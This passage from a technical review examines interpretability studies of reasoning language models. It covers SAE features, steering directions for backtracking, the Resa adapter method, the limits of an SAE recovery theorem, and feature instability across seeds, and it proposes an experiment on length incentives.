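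The SAEs in the last two rows also had two rounds of fine-tuning, while the others had at most one. A second round on the base model with reasoning traces would make the comparison fairer. The gap between 4% and 51% is probably too large for the extra training to fully explain.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same two models without an SAE. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. The team then ran both models on these traces and computed a difference of means for each, using layer-10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

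The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the two were about equally effective. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training gave an existing direction a new use.

The steering direction does not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so its effect must depend on later layers. This makes the result stronger than one obtained by steering at the last layer. The direction also outperformed several controls, including random noise and a direction for deduction, although the noise had some effect too.

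The similarity of 0.74 is less informative. Because the reasoning model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model and both read the same text, many other difference-of-means directions would probably match as well. Comparing the two models' directions for something unrelated to backtracking would show how high the similarity normally is. The direction is also present in much of the text and does not reliably coincide with backtracking, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

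In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason. They trained small SAEs, with 5 to 50 features, on the average activations of sentences from reasoning traces, and treated each feature as a category of reasoning step. For each category, they optimised a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentences.

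In the combined system, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's SAE features determine which vector to add and when. On average, the system steers between 7% and 22% of tokens, depending on the models and the benchmark. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Steered base | Reasoning model accuracy | Gap recovered |
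|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The abstract highlights the 91% figure, but steering recovered only 3.5% of the gap for the Llama models that Galichin's and Ward's teams studied. On the easier GSM8K, it recovered 56% for those models. For Zhang and colleagues' main model and its base, it recovered 17.7%. The evidence that base models can already reason is therefore weakest for the models most relevant to the SAE findings.

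Even the 91% partly reflects a change of style. On that pair, a general vector trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two-thirds of the total gain. Venhoff and colleagues found that this vector makes answers more self-contained and explanatory. Adding the category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%, so the remaining gain of about seven points depends on using the right vector at the right time.

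Some of the gap may also come from how the base model formats its answers. Qwen2.5-32B scored lower on MATH-500 than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score ranged from 0% to 38% depending on the prompt template. The reasoning model also helps select the tokens, because the system tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. A useful control would use the reasoning model to select among tokens from the unsteered base model.

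The findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Ward and colleagues show that a useful direction can exist in a base model without causing backtracking there. Galichin and colleagues show that an SAE rarely learns the features they study until it is trained on the reasoning model's activations. Both could be true if reasoning training makes existing directions more distinct or gives them more influence on the model's behavior.

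Galichin and colleagues go too far when they say that the features are absent from base models, because an SAE can miss a direction that the activations contain. They could test the claim by checking whether the base model's activations vary along the 46 directions in the expected places. Venhoff and colleagues show that some base models can carry out many reasoning steps with help, but their results don't rule out that smaller models learn more than when to use those steps.

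Base models can also reflect without any steering. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. So training seems to amplify reflection that already exists in the base model. None of the three model comparisons tested for length groups, so we don't know whether those also exist before reasoning training.

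### Transferring reasoning ability with an SAE

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) claim in *Resa* that an SAE can transfer reasoning ability from one model to another. They train an SAE on a source model's activations, using questions and answers with no reasoning between them. They then freeze the SAE, insert it into a target model, and train an adapter (a small set of added weights) so that the target's predictions with the SAE match its predictions without it. Finally, they remove the SAE and keep the adapter.

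The target was the same 1.5B distilled Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues studied. Its average scores on six benchmarks were:

| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.2% |
| SAE trained on the reinforcement-learned model | 47.4% |
| SAE trained on the unchanged model | 48.1% |
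| Adapter made with Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5% |

The gain is impressive for about a dollar of training, but the table offers little evidence that the SAE transfers reasoning ability. An SAE from the unchanged model worked as well as one from the model with extra reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues call the unchanged model a base model, but it had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs. Even so, an adapter made with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no training on those outputs, helped almost as much.

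These results fit the idea that the target model already had the ability and needed only a small change to use it. They also fit a less interesting explanation, that adapting to almost any imperfect reconstruction of the activations helps. An SAE with random decoder directions would be a good control.

The features the team associates with reasoning don't predict the gain either. The team counted features active only at the markers around a reasoning trace, then repeated the procedure at 26 layers. The best layer, with an average score of 49.4%, had no such features, while the layer with the most (five) scored 47.7%.

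Wang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern across layers still matches, because both the feature counts and the scores fall into three similar groups of layers. The score groups are centred near layers 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0. But dividing the 26 layers into three equal parts gives centres of about 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2, so the match may show only that both quantities are spread fairly evenly.

### What the recovery theorem proves

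In the theorem that Zhang and colleagues use to link their SAE to the language model, each activation h has the form

```
h = Wa + ε
```

The columns of W are the true directions, a holds their strengths, and ε is a small amount of noise. The theorem lists four conditions:

- The highest cosine similarity between two true directions is at most μ, which is below 1.
- At most k directions are active at once, with k below c/μ for some constant c.
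- The SAE uses ReLU.
- Every active direction has a strength of at least α, which is above zero.

The guarantee that the SAE recovers the true directions applies to any local optimum of its training objective, meaning any solution that no small change can improve. This is a strong guarantee because training can stop at a local optimum even if a much better solution exists elsewhere.

The proof does not establish that training an SAE will recover the true dictionary. It argues that every wrong dictionary has a higher loss than the true one, which would make the true dictionary the best solution overall, but a wrong dictionary could still be a local optimum. The proof also assumes a fixed encoder that already identifies the active true directions, while a real SAE has to learn its encoder and decoder together.

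Checking the conditions on the SAE's learned directions has another problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that the low reconstruction error makes the learned directions a good proxy for the true ones, but a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the activations perfectly and pass the same check.

An example from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, shows how. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions at right angles, and every input has one colour and one shape of equal strength. An SAE could learn these six directions, or it could learn nine combinations such as "blue square". The condition used in the proof, without noise, is (2k − 1)μ < 1:

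| Dictionary | Active features (k) | Highest similarity (μ) | (2k − 1)μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six colours and shapes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine combinations | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly and meet the condition. The wrong one has the lower penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. This is also true under an L1 penalty, because a blue square needs a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. The proof avoids this case by assuming there are inputs where one true direction appears almost alone, but this assumption is not among the four listed conditions.

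Reasoning steps seldom provide such inputs. A step that rechecks a result also has a topic, a format and a position in the response. An SAE might therefore learn a feature for "rechecking algebra late in a solution", which would count as a long-response feature even if the language model represented rechecking, algebra and position separately. Ma and colleagues' theorem describes a different distortion, in which sparsity favours a fixed verbal cue over varied reasoning.

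### SAEs with different seeds and sizes

If every local optimum recovered the true directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too.

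In the small model Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained from different random seeds, shared 42% of them. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B and SAEs with 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. Some unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training objective, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

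It is hard to say how stable Zhang and colleagues' SAE would be across seeds. Smaller dictionaries and L1 penalties gave more overlap between seeds, and their SAE has only 2,048 features and probably uses L1. But longer training also increased overlap, and they trained on responses to only 500 questions. Retraining an SAE this small with ten different seeds would take little compute and would show how stable it is.

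Dictionary size also changes what the features represent. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2. Some features in the larger SAEs carried information that the smaller SAEs missed, while others were finer or combined versions of the smaller SAEs' features. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct set of features.

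Groups of features may be more stable than the features themselves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. However, a distinct set of features reappeared in almost none. These unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and tended to respond to surface forms such as fragments of words.

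However, the unstable features occupied similar regions of the activation space in every SAE. A classifier trained to recognise them by their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides the same region differently. The region is large, though, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some agreement is unsurprising.

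The same could be true of response length. An SAE trained with a new seed might learn different long-response features but place them in the same region, so the length groups would remain. Leask and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues also found similar overall patterns in UMAP plots of SAEs of different sizes. Seed dependence is therefore a bigger problem for labels on individual features, such as the "uncertainty" label on feature 61104, than for claims about clusters.

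SAEs could also hide length structure. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that a standard SAE treats activations as independent, whereas a language model's activations correlate strongly with recent context. Information about the length of a response would probably change slowly from step to step. Nothing in the SAE's loss encourages it to represent such information consistently, and taking one activation per step does not fix this. The method in *Priors in Time* splits each activation into a part that is predictable from context and a part that is new, and it finds temporal structure that SAEs miss.

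Studies by Sheng and colleagues and by Sun, Yan and Weng found differences related to length in raw activations, so the SAE can't have created the whole signal, though it may have shaped the clusters.

### An experiment that could decide

Only the idea that training favours certain lengths has support from a controlled change in training, and that evidence concerns response length, not SAE features. The evidence for a default is behavioural. Many SAE features clearly depend on how researchers train the SAE, but no one appears to have tested whether the length groups do.

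A single experiment could address all three by training copies of one base model on the same questions with different length incentives. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), existing methods provide several: GRPO shares one reward among the tokens of each response, DAPO gives every token in all the responses equal weight, and Dr. GRPO also adjusts the advantage. Another copy could receive a small reward for brevity. The compute required would be manageable, since Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

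The researchers would save checkpoints throughout training and run each one on its own responses and on a fixed set of long and short responses. The fixed set is important because a model that writes longer responses will produce different activations even if its internal organisation has not changed. At each checkpoint, they would train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes, then measure how well the length groups separate after controlling for position and difficulty.

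If training produces the structure, the separation should grow across checkpoints and differ between incentives. If the structure reflects a default, the long-response features should stay active on problems with short solutions. If the SAE imposes it, the groups should change with the SAE's seed or size but hardly change with the incentive.

Distilled models need a similar test because they learn length from examples instead of rewards. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on short correct traces and another on long correct traces for the same questions. In both experiments, the most important comparison is with the base model before reasoning training. If its activations on the fixed text already show the same length groups, that training cannot be their source.
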